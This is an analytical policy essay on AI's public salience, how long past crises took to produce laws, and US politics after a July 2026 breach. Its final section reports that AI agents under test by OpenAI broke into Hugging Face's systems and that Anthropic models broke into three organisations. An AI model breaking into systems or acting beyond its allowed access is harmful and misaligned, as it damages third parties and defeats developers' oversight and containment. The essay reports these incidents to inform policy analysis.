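One reason is that some polls offer a list of options, which reminds people of issues they had forgotten. People who answer in their own words say what is already on their minds. Two pollsters asked similar questions in May 2026. In Puck's *May 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026), 2% of voters picked AI from a list as the biggest issue facing the country, while fewer than 0.5% of adults in Gallup's poll mentioned technology unprompted. The populations differ a little, but the list still seems to have made the result at least four times higher.

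Competition between issues matters more. Puck's respondents had to choose among issues, and 33% chose the cost of living. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), registered voters rated each of 16 issues separately, so they could call both AI and healthcare very important. The shares of registered voters calling each issue very important add up to 823%, so the average voter gave that rating to about eight issues. AI ranked eleventh at 44%, just behind gun policy and abortion and far behind the economy at 84%.

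The Reuters/Ipsos poll in *Nine things on US voters' minds in midterm elections* (2026) asked the same registered voters to name their top issue and to rate the importance of limits on data centre construction. The cost of living was the top issue for 48%, democratic norms for 26% and immigration for 13%, which left 13% for everything else, including people who weren't sure. Yet 42% rated limits on data centre construction as very important or the most important issue. So at least two-thirds of that 42% named something else as their top issue.

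In its own pre-election question, Gallup asked voters from 1 to 19 October to rate the importance of each issue. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) listed the economy, healthcare and the Iran war as the top issues. According to UA.News' *Gallup names top US voter concerns ahead of midterm elections*, which relayed a report in The Hill, 50% of registered voters called the economy extremely important, 50% healthcare, 47% the war and about 40% immigration. Climate change came last of the 11 topics, at 29%. If AI was among those topics, its share must have been between 29% and 47%. That would be dozens of times the technology figure from Gallup's monthly question, although Gallup asked both questions in the same country within a few weeks of each other.

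The highest figure, 56%, comes from the NBC News exit poll. *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, by Nazzaro and Frazin, reports that 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. It describes the question as one about data centres alone, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports the 56% as the share for whom "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor. If the question named both, the 56% could include voters who fear superhuman machines as well as voters who resent higher electricity bills.

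CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. American networks have often shared exit poll interviews, so the CBS result may not be independent confirmation. Voters were also explaining a choice they had just made. Someone who voted mainly on prices might still agree that data centres were a major factor, especially if the winning candidate had talked about them all autumn.

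The answers also depend on which rival issues a pollster offers. UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues* reports that a September Emerson poll placed AI regulation directly behind immigration and gasoline prices among important issues. It also mentions an open-ended Pew question in which government ethics came second to the economy, with only 9% of voters naming it. Open-ended answers can be spread across many issues, so 1% is not as low as it looks beside 44% from a rating question, though it is still only a ninth of the share that government ethics got.

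### Data centres and AI safety are different worries

Much of the public anger about AI in 2026 was about data centres. Pew found that 61% of registered voters disliked political leaders who supported building data centres in the voters' area, and 8% liked such leaders. The split was 75% to 5% among supporters of Democratic candidates and 44% to 14% among supporters of Republican candidates, 42% of whom were indifferent. Nazzaro and Frazin report that in the NBC poll, 76% would oppose a new data centre in their own community.

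People oppose data centres for several reasons, most of which have little to do with AI systems escaping control. Earlier CBS polling in 2026 found that scepticism came from the expected effects on the environment and resources, though more people thought data centres would be good for local tax revenue than bad. Lori Lodes, president of the campaign group Climate Power, told reporters that the issue "really defined affordability" for voters. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI saw the buildings as a symbol of fears about job losses, rising energy prices and the power of rich technology companies. Both run organisations that gain if voters share their priorities, but in both accounts money was a large part of the opposition.

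Timing is another reason to treat the two worries separately. Democrats had coalesced around the issue of data centres about a year before the election, according to Nazzaro and Frazin, and the committee that runs Republican Senate campaigns warned earlier in 2026 that the issue was hurting its candidate in Ohio. Opposition was well established before the July breach. No pollster seems to have asked voters NBC's question before July, so nobody can say how much of the 56%, if any, the breach added.

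A reasonable counterargument is that opposition to data centres is partly opposition to AI, so a safety incident could draw on it. CBS found that people who think AI does more harm than good, a majority of voters, oppose a data centre in their community, while those who think AI will help society are more open to one. Data centres are also among the few parts of the AI industry that people can see. AI incidents usually lack the definable place that Birkland's definition requires, but a data centre has a location where politicians can appear.

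The CBS finding only partly supports this. Party loyalty could produce the same pattern, because Democrats are both more worried about AI and more hostile to data centres. Even if the link is real, it connects data centres to a general feeling that AI is harmful, which may come from worries about jobs, schools or fake videos. A law that made data centres pay for their own electricity would satisfy many of these voters without placing any safety duty on frontier developers. The 56% may therefore describe a high attention floor for energy and planning bills, but it doesn't establish one for AI safety bills.

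Before the breach, congressional staff seem to have been closer to the low numbers than to the high ones. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among the three issues that mattered most to voters in November, compared with 93% for inflation and the cost of living. Democratic and Republican staffers barely differed, at 7% and 5%. The survey is a useful hint about legislators, whom the studies of fading attention leave out. It may be out of date, because staffers who watched candidates lose over data centres have probably changed their minds about that issue, though perhaps not about AI safety.

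### How attention data on AI can mislead

Search data are also hard to interpret. Google searches for "AI safety" plateaued from June to August 2025, and nobody has convincingly explained why. News could have caused the plateau, but so could a popular course, companies writing policies for their staff, or a quirk in how Google samples less common searches. Google also reports search interest on a scale from 0 to 100 relative to the highest point in the chosen period, so the same month can look busy or quiet depending on whether that period includes a big spike.

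An unexplained plateau in attention distorts the estimated window most when someone uses it as the floor. In the half-life model with a 7-day half-life, raising the floor from 5 to 15 keeps attention above the threshold for 29 days instead of 19. An analyst who mistook attention from a summer of coursework for lasting public interest would overestimate the window by about half.

Product launches also make it hard to tell why people are searching for AI. OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023, and the letter calling for a pause appeared eight days later. A spike in searches for "AI" that month includes searches by students trying the new model and by people alarmed by the letter, which was itself partly a response to the model. Separating the two groups would require search terms that only one of them uses, such as the name of the organisation behind the letter.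 Mythos Preview poses the same difficulty in a single event, because it was both a new product and a reason for worry.

Some incidents also go viral without mattering much. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, and the story spread worldwide although nobody was hurt. Sydney's threats had a similar appeal. An analyst who selected AI incidents by peak attention would include many like these, and would end up measuring how long amusing stories hold attention. A list of the most serious incidents would include some that got little attention, because they were disclosed in technical reports that few people read. The five events in this section are the ones people remember, which probably makes attention to AI look more durable than it usually is.

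### Does concern about AI rise in steps?

Some advocates of AI regulation hope that each alarming event leaves the public permanently more worried. If they are right, baseline attention rises with every incident, and a policy window might eventually stay open. To confirm this, a time series of public attention would have to be flat before an event, jump at the event and then stay at the higher level.

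The best evidence for a lasting step up in public concern comes from 2023. In Pew's regular surveys on AI, the share of American adults who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in late 2022 to 52% in August 2023, then stayed near that level, at 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025. However, the first of those surveys took place about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and the rise that followed spans GPT-4, both open letters and a great deal of ordinary use, so the surveys can't show which of these raised concern. The 2024 and 2025 surveys found no second rise, although AI companies released many models that were more capable in those years.

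A second rise may have begun in 2026. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reported in September that 27% of American workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. Two readings a year apart can't distinguish a sudden jump in July from a steady climb of a little over half a point a month. The climb seems at least as likely, because fear of losing a job to software has no obvious connection with a break-in at a company that hosts AI models. In Pew's polling, concern about people being unable to find jobs rose four points between July and October 2026, but concern about gas and energy prices rose 14 points, so Americans were becoming gloomier about the economy in general.

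Polling on energy prices also shows what a clear jump in public concern looks like. In January 2026, before the war with Iran, 43% of adults were very concerned about the price of gasoline and energy. That rose to 60% by July and 74% by October. No AI event has shifted answers to a repeated poll question that far in so short a time. The 2023 change was 14 points over most of a year.

The evidence for step increases is even weaker for salience than for concern. Gallup's figure for technology rose in April and fell in May, which is consistent with a return to the old level, and its two readings of 1% after July are too small to distinguish from chance. Concern may therefore be rising in steps, with one clear step in 2023 and perhaps another under way, but the share of people who have AI on their minds has hardly moved.

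Whether that matters depends on how much public concern it takes for legislators to act. In September 2026, 7% of Gallup's respondents named the war as the most important problem, and UA.News reports that four Republican senators broke with their party that month to support a limit on the conflict. The comparison is loose, because votes on wars differ from votes on other issues and one case can't establish a threshold. But if AI needed similar public concern to split a party, its share would have to grow about sevenfold from September's 1%, and the July breach raised it by a percentage point at most.

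## How long did past crises take to produce laws?

After major crises, governments have usually taken their first emergency measures within seven weeks. Broad laws have tended to come between eight months and two years after the event. Lawmakers can therefore act long after news coverage has faded, but usually a later event has kept the bill moving. After some crises, they never pass a major law.

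The table lists 15 official responses to eight crises, sorted by enactment lag. The lag for an order or directive runs to the day officials issued or announced it.

| Event | Date of event | Response | Date signed or issued | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Emergency measures** | | | | |
| Second Boeing 737 MAX crash | 10 Mar 2019 | Order grounding the aircraft | 13 Mar 2019 | 3 |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | 7 May 2021 | Executive Order 14028 on cybersecurity | 12 May 2021 | 5 |
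| Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 15 Sep 2008 | Emergency Economic Stabilization Act (the bank rescue) | 3 Oct 2008 | 18 |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | 7 May 2021 | First pipeline security directive | 27 May 2021 | 20 |
| September 11 attacks | 11 Sep 2001 | Patriot Act | 26 Oct 2001 | 45 |
| **Broader laws** | | | | |
| September 11 attacks | 11 Sep 2001 | Aviation and Transportation Security Act | 19 Nov 2001 | 69 |
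| Enron's bankruptcy | 2 Dec 2001 | Sarbanes-Oxley Act | 30 Jul 2002 | 240 |
| Launch of Sputnik | 4 Oct 1957 | National Aeronautics and Space Act | 29 Jul 1958 | 298 |
| Colonial Pipeline attack | 7 May 2021 | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act | 15 Mar 2022 | 312 |
| Launch of Sputnik | 4 Oct 1957 | National Defense Education Act | 2 Sep 1958 | 333 |
| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill | 24 Mar 1989 | Oil Pollution Act | 18 Aug 1990 | 512 |
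| Collapse of Lehman Brothers | 15 Sep 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act | 21 Jul 2010 | 674 |
| First Boeing 737 MAX crash | 29 Oct 2018 | Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act | 27 Dec 2020 | 790 |
| September 11 attacks | 11 Sep 2001 | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act | 17 Dec 2004 | 1,193 |
| Grenfell Tower fire, London | 14 Jun 2017 | Building Safety Act (UK) | 28 Apr 2022 | 1,779 |

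The signing dates of the financial laws come from the *Emergency Economic Stabilization Act of 2008* (2008), the *Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2010) and the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (2002) on govinfo, the US government's online archive of statutes. The date of the education act comes from the *Act of September 2, 1958* (1958) on DocsTeach, a National Archives website.

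Among the ten broader laws, the median lag is about 14 months, and six of the ten took between eight months and two years. Most of them are framework statutes, although the education act was mainly a spending law.

The starting dates are partly a matter of judgement. Enron was visibly in trouble six weeks before it filed for bankruptcy, and the financial crisis was more than a year old when Lehman failed. The aircraft certification act took 26 months counting from the Lion Air crash in Indonesia, but under 22 months counting from the Ethiopian Airlines crash, when regulators around the world stopped treating the first crash as an isolated accident.

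### Why emergency measures come first

Most emergency measures were quick because officials used powers they already had. The Federal Aviation Administration needed no new law to ground the 737 MAX. After the Colonial Pipeline ransomware attack in 2021, the Transportation Security Administration ordered pipeline companies to act under its existing power to issue security directives. Congress had given it that power in 2001, in the act that created the agency after the September 11 attacks.

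After a ransomware attack, Colonial Pipeline shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the American east coast. *The Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (Easterly and Fanning, 2023) describes lines of cars at petrol stations and people filling bags with fuel. TSA's first directive only required pipeline companies to report cyber incidents, appoint a coordinator who could be reached at any hour, and review their own practices within 30 days (TSA, *DHS Announces New Cybersecurity Requirements for Critical Pipeline Owners and Operators*, 2021). A stricter directive, which required them to install specific protections, came 74 days after the shutdown (TSA, *DHS announces new cybersecurity requirements for critical pipeline owners and operators*, 2021). So even an agency that could act without new legislation took two and a half months to require specific protections.

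Legislatures can also move in weeks if delay is obviously doing harm. The House of Representatives rejected the bank rescue on 29 September 2008. CCBJ's *An Overview Of The Emergency Economic Stabilization Act Of 2008* records that the Dow Jones then had its largest one-day fall in history, and President Bush signed an amended version four days later. Members of Congress rarely see the damage from a "no" vote within hours. An AI incident would put similar pressure on them only if it were still doing damage while they debated, for example by keeping banks offline.

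The Patriot Act is an awkward case because it was fast but not narrow. It amended laws in 15 titles of the United States Code and widened the government's surveillance powers. Once the final bill reached the House, both chambers passed it in three days, from 23 to 25 October, according to govinfo's *USA PATRIOT ACT* (2001). The final text kept a version of the House's sunset provision, under which some of the new powers would expire unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Terrorism Legislation* (2001). Sunsets make it easier for hesitant legislators to vote for a bill they have barely read, but they also guarantee a second debate, when the alarm may have passed.

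Less than four weeks later, Congress passed the law that created the TSA, the only law in the table that set up a lasting regulator within ten weeks. Nearly 3,000 people had died, the public knew how the hijackers had got onto the planes, and the remedy (federal screeners in place of private contractors) was easy to describe. A mass-casualty event with a clear cause can evidently produce a framework statute in little more than two months. No other crisis in the table came close to that speed, so this one is better treated as the fast end of the range than as a typical case.

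### How laws passed after the headlines faded

If the half-life model is right, too little attention would have remained from the original shock to get the slower laws passed. The records of individual laws show other factors that probably kept those bills under consideration.

*30 Years Ago*, a timeline by the federal agency NOAA, lists ten more oil spills between *Exxon Valdez* and President Bush's signing of the Oil Pollution Act. Three of them happened within about a day in June 1989, in Rhode Island, the Delaware River and the Houston Ship Channel. In June 1990 the tanker *Mega Borg* released 5.1 million gallons off Texas, almost half as much as *Exxon Valdez*. NOAA (2015) invites readers to imagine hearing on the news "again and again about yet another oil spill".

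The repeated spills only partly explain why the bill passed. There were ten, about seven weeks apart on average, with one gap of 114 days, and most were a small fraction of the size of the first. If public attention halves every week, spills that infrequent could not keep it continuously high. The votes also suggest that the bill was in little danger of losing support. The House passed it by 375 to 5 in November 1989, 230 days after the first spill, and the Senate passed its own version ten days later. Congress spent the remaining nine months reconciling the two versions, and both chambers approved the result unanimously. Repeated spills may have made it embarrassing to let the talks fail, but that is a smaller effect than holding the public's interest. The first version of the bill had also been introduced eight days before the disaster.

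Alaska moved on a similar schedule. According to Hakai Magazine's *30 Years of OPA90*, the state pushed the oil industry to adopt stricter safety practices within weeks, and its legislature wrote them into law just over a year after the spill.

The Space Act also progressed unevenly. Congress held hearings but had no bill to vote on for more than six months after Sputnik. NASA's *65 Years Ago* describes six weeks of hearings under Lyndon Johnson, then the Senate majority leader, with 73 expert witnesses and more than 1,300 pages of testimony. During that period, on 6 December 1957, the American Vanguard rocket rose about four feet and exploded in front of the world's press. President Eisenhower asked for a civilian space agency on 2 April 1958, members introduced bills twelve days later, and the Soviet Union launched the much heavier Sputnik 3 in May. The House passed its bill on 2 June and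 the Senate passed its own on 16 June. Eisenhower signed the act 106 days after the bills were introduced.

NASA credits both Vanguard's failure and Sputnik 3 with adding urgency. The claim about Sputnik 3 is harder to believe, because by its launch in May the president and both parties in Congress already wanted a bill. The Cold War rivalry also mattered, because the Soviet Union was still launching satellites and the urgency didn't depend on Americans remembering the one from October.

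President Biden signed the 2022 incident-reporting act 312 days after the Colonial Pipeline attack and 19 days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The act is usually described as a response to Colonial, and Georgetown Law's *Cybersecurity Policy Responses to the Colonial Pipeline Ransomware Attack* lists it as one. But in December 2021, seven months after the attack, negotiators left incident reporting out of the annual defence bill, and a forecaster who stopped watching then would have recorded a failure. Russia invaded on 24 February 2022, and Congress passed the measure on 11 March as part of a large spending bill. Sidley's *Congress Passes Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022* attributes the bipartisan support to the increased cyber risk that followed the invasion.

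The new duties did not take effect when the act was signed, either. Operators of critical infrastructure must report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but only once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has written a detailed rule. Under the timetable Congress set, the final rule was due in autumn 2025 (*CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). In July 2026, CISA expected to finish it by September, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026). On 4 September, more than five years after the attack, *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) said only that the rule "may finally be taking shape".

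Congress also passed the aircraft certification act as part of a larger bill, the spending and pandemic relief package of December 2020, and few people outside aviation noticed. By then a House committee had published a long investigation of Boeing and its regulator, the victims' families had lobbied for almost two years, and the aircraft had been grounded until the month before. While the planes were grounded, regulators had to decide whether to let them fly again, and reporters had a reason to ask about it.

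Public attention stayed high before Dodd-Frank because the financial crisis was still hurting people. Unemployment reached 10% a year after Lehman collapsed, and voters were still worried about their mortgages. People also kept suffering harm after Britain's Grenfell fire, which killed 72 people. Owners of flats in other blocks learned that their buildings had dangerous cladding too, that they couldn't sell, and that they might have to pay for the repairs, so they had good reason to keep writing to their members of Parliament. The Building Safety Act still took almost five years. Britain's government normally controls enough votes to pass what it likes, so a blocked legislature doesn't explain the delay. Ministers commissioned a review, consulted on it, published a draft bill in 2020 and introduced the bill in Parliament in 2021, while Brexit and the pandemic took up much of their time.

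Elections can have the same effect as a new shock. The securities acts of 1933 and 1934 followed the 1929 stock market crash (Congressional Research Service, 2002). The first passed about 43 months after the crash, once the Depression had deepened and voters had replaced both the president and the majority in Congress. In 1930, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the window had closed.

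### WorldCom and Sarbanes-Oxley

The clearest example of a second shock is the accounting scandal at WorldCom, a telephone company, which followed the collapse of Enron. Enron, an energy trader that had hidden its debts through complicated accounting, filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Representative Michael Oxley introduced a bill on auditing and company accounts on 14 February 2002, according to ProPublica's *H.R.3763*. The House passed it on 24 April by 334 votes to 90. Many critics thought it weak because it left much of the detail to the existing securities regulator. Senator Paul Sarbanes had a stricter bill that would set up an independent board to oversee auditors. The Senate banking committee approved it on 18 June by 17 votes to 4. Parts of the accounting profession opposed it, and the full Senate had not yet debated it when the WorldCom scandal broke.

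On 25 June, 205 days after Enron's bankruptcy, WorldCom announced that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of ordinary running costs as if they were investments. This had turned losses into profits. The trick was much simpler than Enron's, and anyone who has ever kept household accounts could see what was wrong with it. Events then moved quickly:

- 15 July (day 20 after the disclosure): the Senate passed Sarbanes's bill by 97 votes to 0.
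- 21 July (day 26): WorldCom filed for what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history.
- 25 July (day 30): both chambers passed the final text, the House by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0.
- 30 July (day 35): President Bush signed it.

The half-life model fits this timing fairly well, since the Senate acted on fresh alarm about WorldCom. If attention to each scandal had a 30-day half-life, less than 1% of the Enron spike would have been left when WorldCom made its announcement. Even with a 7-day half-life, about 14% of the WorldCom spike would have been left when the Senate voted.

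The WorldCom disclosure probably affected the strength of the law more than its existence. Sarbanes had his committee majority a week before the disclosure, so some kind of act might have passed that year anyway. Share prices also fell sharply in July, and every member of the House faced an election in November. But the change in votes is hard to explain without WorldCom. Opposition in the House fell from 90 members to three in three months, even though the final act largely followed the Senate's tougher version.

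The 35-day lag measures how long Congress took to pass a law after a second shock, when one chamber had already passed a bill and a committee in the other had approved a better one. It is therefore a poor estimate of how fast Congress can regulate an industry. If Enron had never failed and WorldCom had confessed in December 2001, Congress would have had neither bill. The same confession might then have led to hearings, followed by a law in 2003 or no law at all.

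### The 9/11 Commission and intelligence reform

An official inquiry can act as a second shock on a date that people know in advance. The best-known case is the 9/11 Commission (formally the National Commission on Terrorist Attacks Upon the United States). President Bush at first opposed an independent inquiry, while relatives of the victims campaigned for one. He signed the law that set up the commission in November 2002, more than 14 months after the attacks. All ten members, five Republicans and five Democrats, signed the final report, which they published on 22 July 2004, 1,045 days after the attacks.

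The report was a readable account of the attacks and became a bestseller. Its recommendations included a single director over the country's intelligence agencies and a national centre for counterterrorism. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate for president, backed the recommendations almost immediately, and President Bush endorsed an intelligence director on 2 August. Committees held hearings during the August recess, when members are normally at home. The Senate passed a bill 96 to 2 on 6 October.

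The reform then nearly failed. On 20 November, after the election, two Republican committee chairmen in the House blocked a compromise, partly because they feared the Pentagon would lose control of intelligence that troops needed. The commissioners and the families kept pressing for reform, the White House lobbied the House, and the bill passed in the second week of December. President Bush signed it on 17 December 2004, 148 days after the report and 1,193 days after the attacks.

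In December 2002, a joint investigation by the intelligence committees of Congress had already recommended a powerful director of national intelligence. Nothing came of that recommendation for 19 months. Since the commission proposed the same idea, its contribution must have been its public hearings, its unanimity, and its members' continued campaigning after the report.

Luck played a part too. The report appeared a little over three months before a close presidential election, when neither candidate wanted to look complacent about terrorism. Two weeks earlier, a Senate committee had harshly criticised the intelligence on Iraq's supposed weapons, which gave the public a second reason to think that the agencies needed reform. Without the election and the Iraq findings, the report might have had as little effect as the joint inquiry's. We can't infer from one success under such favourable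 conditions how often commissions produce laws.

Even so, 148 days is a useful figure. The commission's report was received far better than most, yet the law still took that long and almost failed.

### Crises that produced no major law

The lags in the table measure how long a law took when a crisis led to one. They don't show how likely a crisis is to lead to a law, because every crisis in the table did. People remember *Exxon Valdez* in discussions of regulation partly because the Oil Pollution Act followed it. Crises that changed little drop out of tables like this one, so anyone who plans from it will overestimate the chance of a law.

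The next table lists four shocks after which Congress had a specific proposal but did not pass it.

| Event | Date | Main proposal | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Deepwater Horizon* blowout | 20 Apr 2010 | CLEAR Act, on offshore drilling | House passed it on day 101; no Senate vote |
| Sandy Hook school shooting | 14 Dec 2012 | Wider background checks for gun buyers | Fell short of 60 Senate votes on day 124 |
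| Equifax data breach | 7 Sep 2017 (disclosed) | Data Breach Prevention and Compensation Act | Never left committee |
| East Palestine derailment, Ohio | 3 Feb 2023 | Railway Safety Act | Senate committee approved it on day 96; no floor vote before that Congress ended |

*Deepwater Horizon* is the most instructive comparison because it was a larger version of *Exxon Valdez*, which did lead to a law. The explosion killed 11 workers, and the well then released more than ten times as much oil as *Exxon Valdez* had. The House passed a drilling bill in less than half the time it had taken to pass its oil spill bill in 1989. But engineers had capped the well two weeks before the vote, so the live pictures of gushing oil had stopped. The Obama administration had already suspended deepwater drilling and begun to break up the agency that supervised it, which made a statute look less necessary. Republicans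 took the House that November. Congress passed a law in 2012 on how to share out the fines, but it never passed one on drilling safety.

After a Norfolk Southern train carrying vinyl chloride derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, officials burned the chemical to prevent an explosion, and the black cloud over the small town led the news for weeks. Within a month of the derailment, Ohio's two senators, a Democrat and a Republican, sponsored the Railway Safety Act together. Despite this support and the publicity, the bill did not pass. Railway companies objected to its cost, Senate leaders never gave it floor time, and it expired with the Congress in January 2025.

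At around day 100, both bills had got further than the Oil Pollution Act or any post-Sputnik bill had at the same point, so early momentum is a weak sign that a law is coming. Officials took emergency measures in the failed cases too. On day 18, the Environmental Protection Agency ordered Norfolk Southern to clean up East Palestine. A president or an agency can nearly always act under existing powers, even if Congress never passes a framework statute.

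The Equifax data breach may be the closest precedent for a contained AI breach. The credit agency lost personal data on about 147 million Americans, more than half the adult population, but nobody died and few people could trace a particular loss to the theft. Eight months later, Congress made credit freezes free as part of a bank deregulation bill, a very small response for a breach of that size.

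These four cases are hand-picked, so they have their own selection bias. They show that large shocks can fail to produce laws, but not how often this happens.

### How often do disasters lead to new policy?

Few researchers have tried to measure this. The largest attempt, *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), compared 85 countries and found no link between exposure to natural hazards and policy change. Between 2007 and 2015, these governments graded themselves from 1 to 5 on 22 activities that reduce the risk from disasters, such as early warning systems and emergency planning. The study tested whether the change in a country's average grade between the first four years and the second four was larger where floods, storms and other natural hazards had been unusually frequent or severe by that country's own standards.

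The relationship was very weak and slightly negative, whether severity was measured by deaths, people affected or economic losses. It stayed that way after controlling for national income, hazard type and each country's initial rating of itself.

About three-quarters of the countries reported progress over the period. A researcher who had looked only at the badly hit countries would probably have found most of them improving and might have credited the disasters, but countries with quieter years improved too. Lists of crises and the laws that followed may mislead in the same way, because they leave out periods without a crisis.

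For a forecast about AI, though, the study has serious limits. Governments graded themselves. Averages over four years would blur a burst of activity in the weeks after a disaster, and the grades measure progress on a fixed international checklist rather than new laws. Japan's score barely moved, although the exposure period included the tsunami of March 2011. The checklist missed the most important change, which was that Japan replaced its nuclear regulator and rethought its energy policy after the tsunami caused the Fukushima nuclear accident. Natural hazards are also familiar, so a country that has had floods for centuries already has flood policies, whereas a new kind of accident may reveal that there are no rules at all.

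Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) describes the earlier evidence as individual case studies, which explains why researchers had been so divided. A somewhat larger American study, published in *Policy Sciences* in 2020, compared 15 extreme weather events between March 2012 and June 2017. Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020) reports that how much policy changed depended on a combination of factors, notably the number of deaths and the extent of media coverage. That fits the air crash data, in which deaths raised the peak of attention. It also suggests that the average of zero found by Nohrstedt and colleagues may include some disasters that changed policy a great deal and others that changed nothing. But 15 events are too few to separate the effects of deaths and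 coverage, because deadly events get more coverage.

International agreements show the same unevenness. The Substack blog theoptionspace compared several crises to see which had led to treaties. Chernobyl, in April 1986, produced two binding conventions within five months. Three Mile Island produced none, because no radiation crossed a border and the United States could fix its own rules. Fukushima has the same top rating as Chernobyl on the international scale of nuclear accidents, yet governments agreed only on a non-binding action plan. The author chose cases that people often cite in debates about AI, which leaves out crises that nobody cites, but the list does include crises that produced no treaty.

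None of this work supplies the figure a forecaster most needs, which is the share of comparable shocks that are followed by a major national law. The table of lags can still be useful if we keep the two questions apart. Let p be the chance that a crisis ever leads to a broad law, and let G(t) be the share of such laws that governments sign within t days. Then

P(law within t days) = p · G(t)

In the table, five of the ten broader laws came within a year and seven within two years, so G is roughly 0.5 at one year and 0.7 at two. If half of all serious crises eventually produce a broad law, the chance that a given crisis produces one is 25% within a year and 35% within two. If only one in five does, the chances are 10% and 14%.

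These numbers are rough. The ten laws came from eight events, so they are not ten independent observations, and a different choice of crises would move G by ten or twenty points. The estimate of p matters more, because raising it from one in five to one in two multiplies every answer by two and a half, and the table contains no information about p.

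## What happened in politics after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computers. Nobody was physically hurt, and OpenAI moved to contain the agents when it realised they were its own.

By early December, Congress had passed no AI safety law in response. Senators came closest in the second week of September, when a bipartisan bill seemed to be days away, but their talks had stalled by 29 September, 71 days after OpenAI found that its agents were responsible for the breach. President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord that day. California had already enacted some mild rules for AI auditors. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, so advocates of a federal law may get a second chance in January 2027.

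### The chronology

According to its technical report, OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and the table counts days from that date.

| Date (2026) | Day | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | −4 | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 20 July | 0 | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23 July | 3 | House members introduce the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act |
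| 30 July | 10 | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations |
| 26 August | 37 | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports on the breach |
| 9 September | 51 | OpenAI declares that "the AI policy window is open"; California enacts SB 813 and AB 1405 |
| 10 September | 52 | Press report that senators may introduce a bipartisan bill the next week |
| 16 September | 58 | Press report that the window before the election is "essentially shut" |
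| 25 September | 67 | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
| 29 September | 71 | Senate talks stall; Trump and six companies sign the White House accord |
| 3 November | 106 | Democrats win the House and the Senate |

This table makes the breach look more influential than it was, because legislators had started work on several of these measures beforehand. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues a week after Hugging Face's disclosure. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, they drew it from a broader draft called the Great American AI Act. The breach can't have inspired most of the bill, because the proposal was drafted before it happened.

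The bill would require frontier developers to undergo independent audits, report incidents and keep assessing catastrophic risks, with duties that vary by company size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). In the version described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions created an "imminent catastrophic risk". The much narrower AI Kill Switch Act, from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to maintain ways of shutting them down.

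The breach had a clearer effect on later proposals. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for new FRONTIER Act language on containment, meaning measures that keep an AI system on the computers where its developer put it. He also wanted a committee vote on the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). On 9 September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler cited the breach when they announced the Stop Rogue AI Act, under which a federal standards agency would write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents.

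Later that summer, Anadolu Agency reported that Anthropic had admitted its own models broke into three organisations during misconfigured tests. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined the July attack. Congress is normally away in August, so committees could do little with these disclosures at the time.

### How the Senate talks sped up and stalled

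The most important talks were between John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs its commerce committee, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They sped up the week Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. Coxon, who had worked on training models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accused the two companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a scientist who still worked at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%.

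Talks on the AI bill were under way before Coxon resigned. Thune told Reuters in July that the bill would address "catastrophic risks", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met Cruz on 29 July, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reports that Coxon's letter drew more than 100 million views within days, but it overstates the letter's effect when it says the letter got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate behind one piece of legislation.

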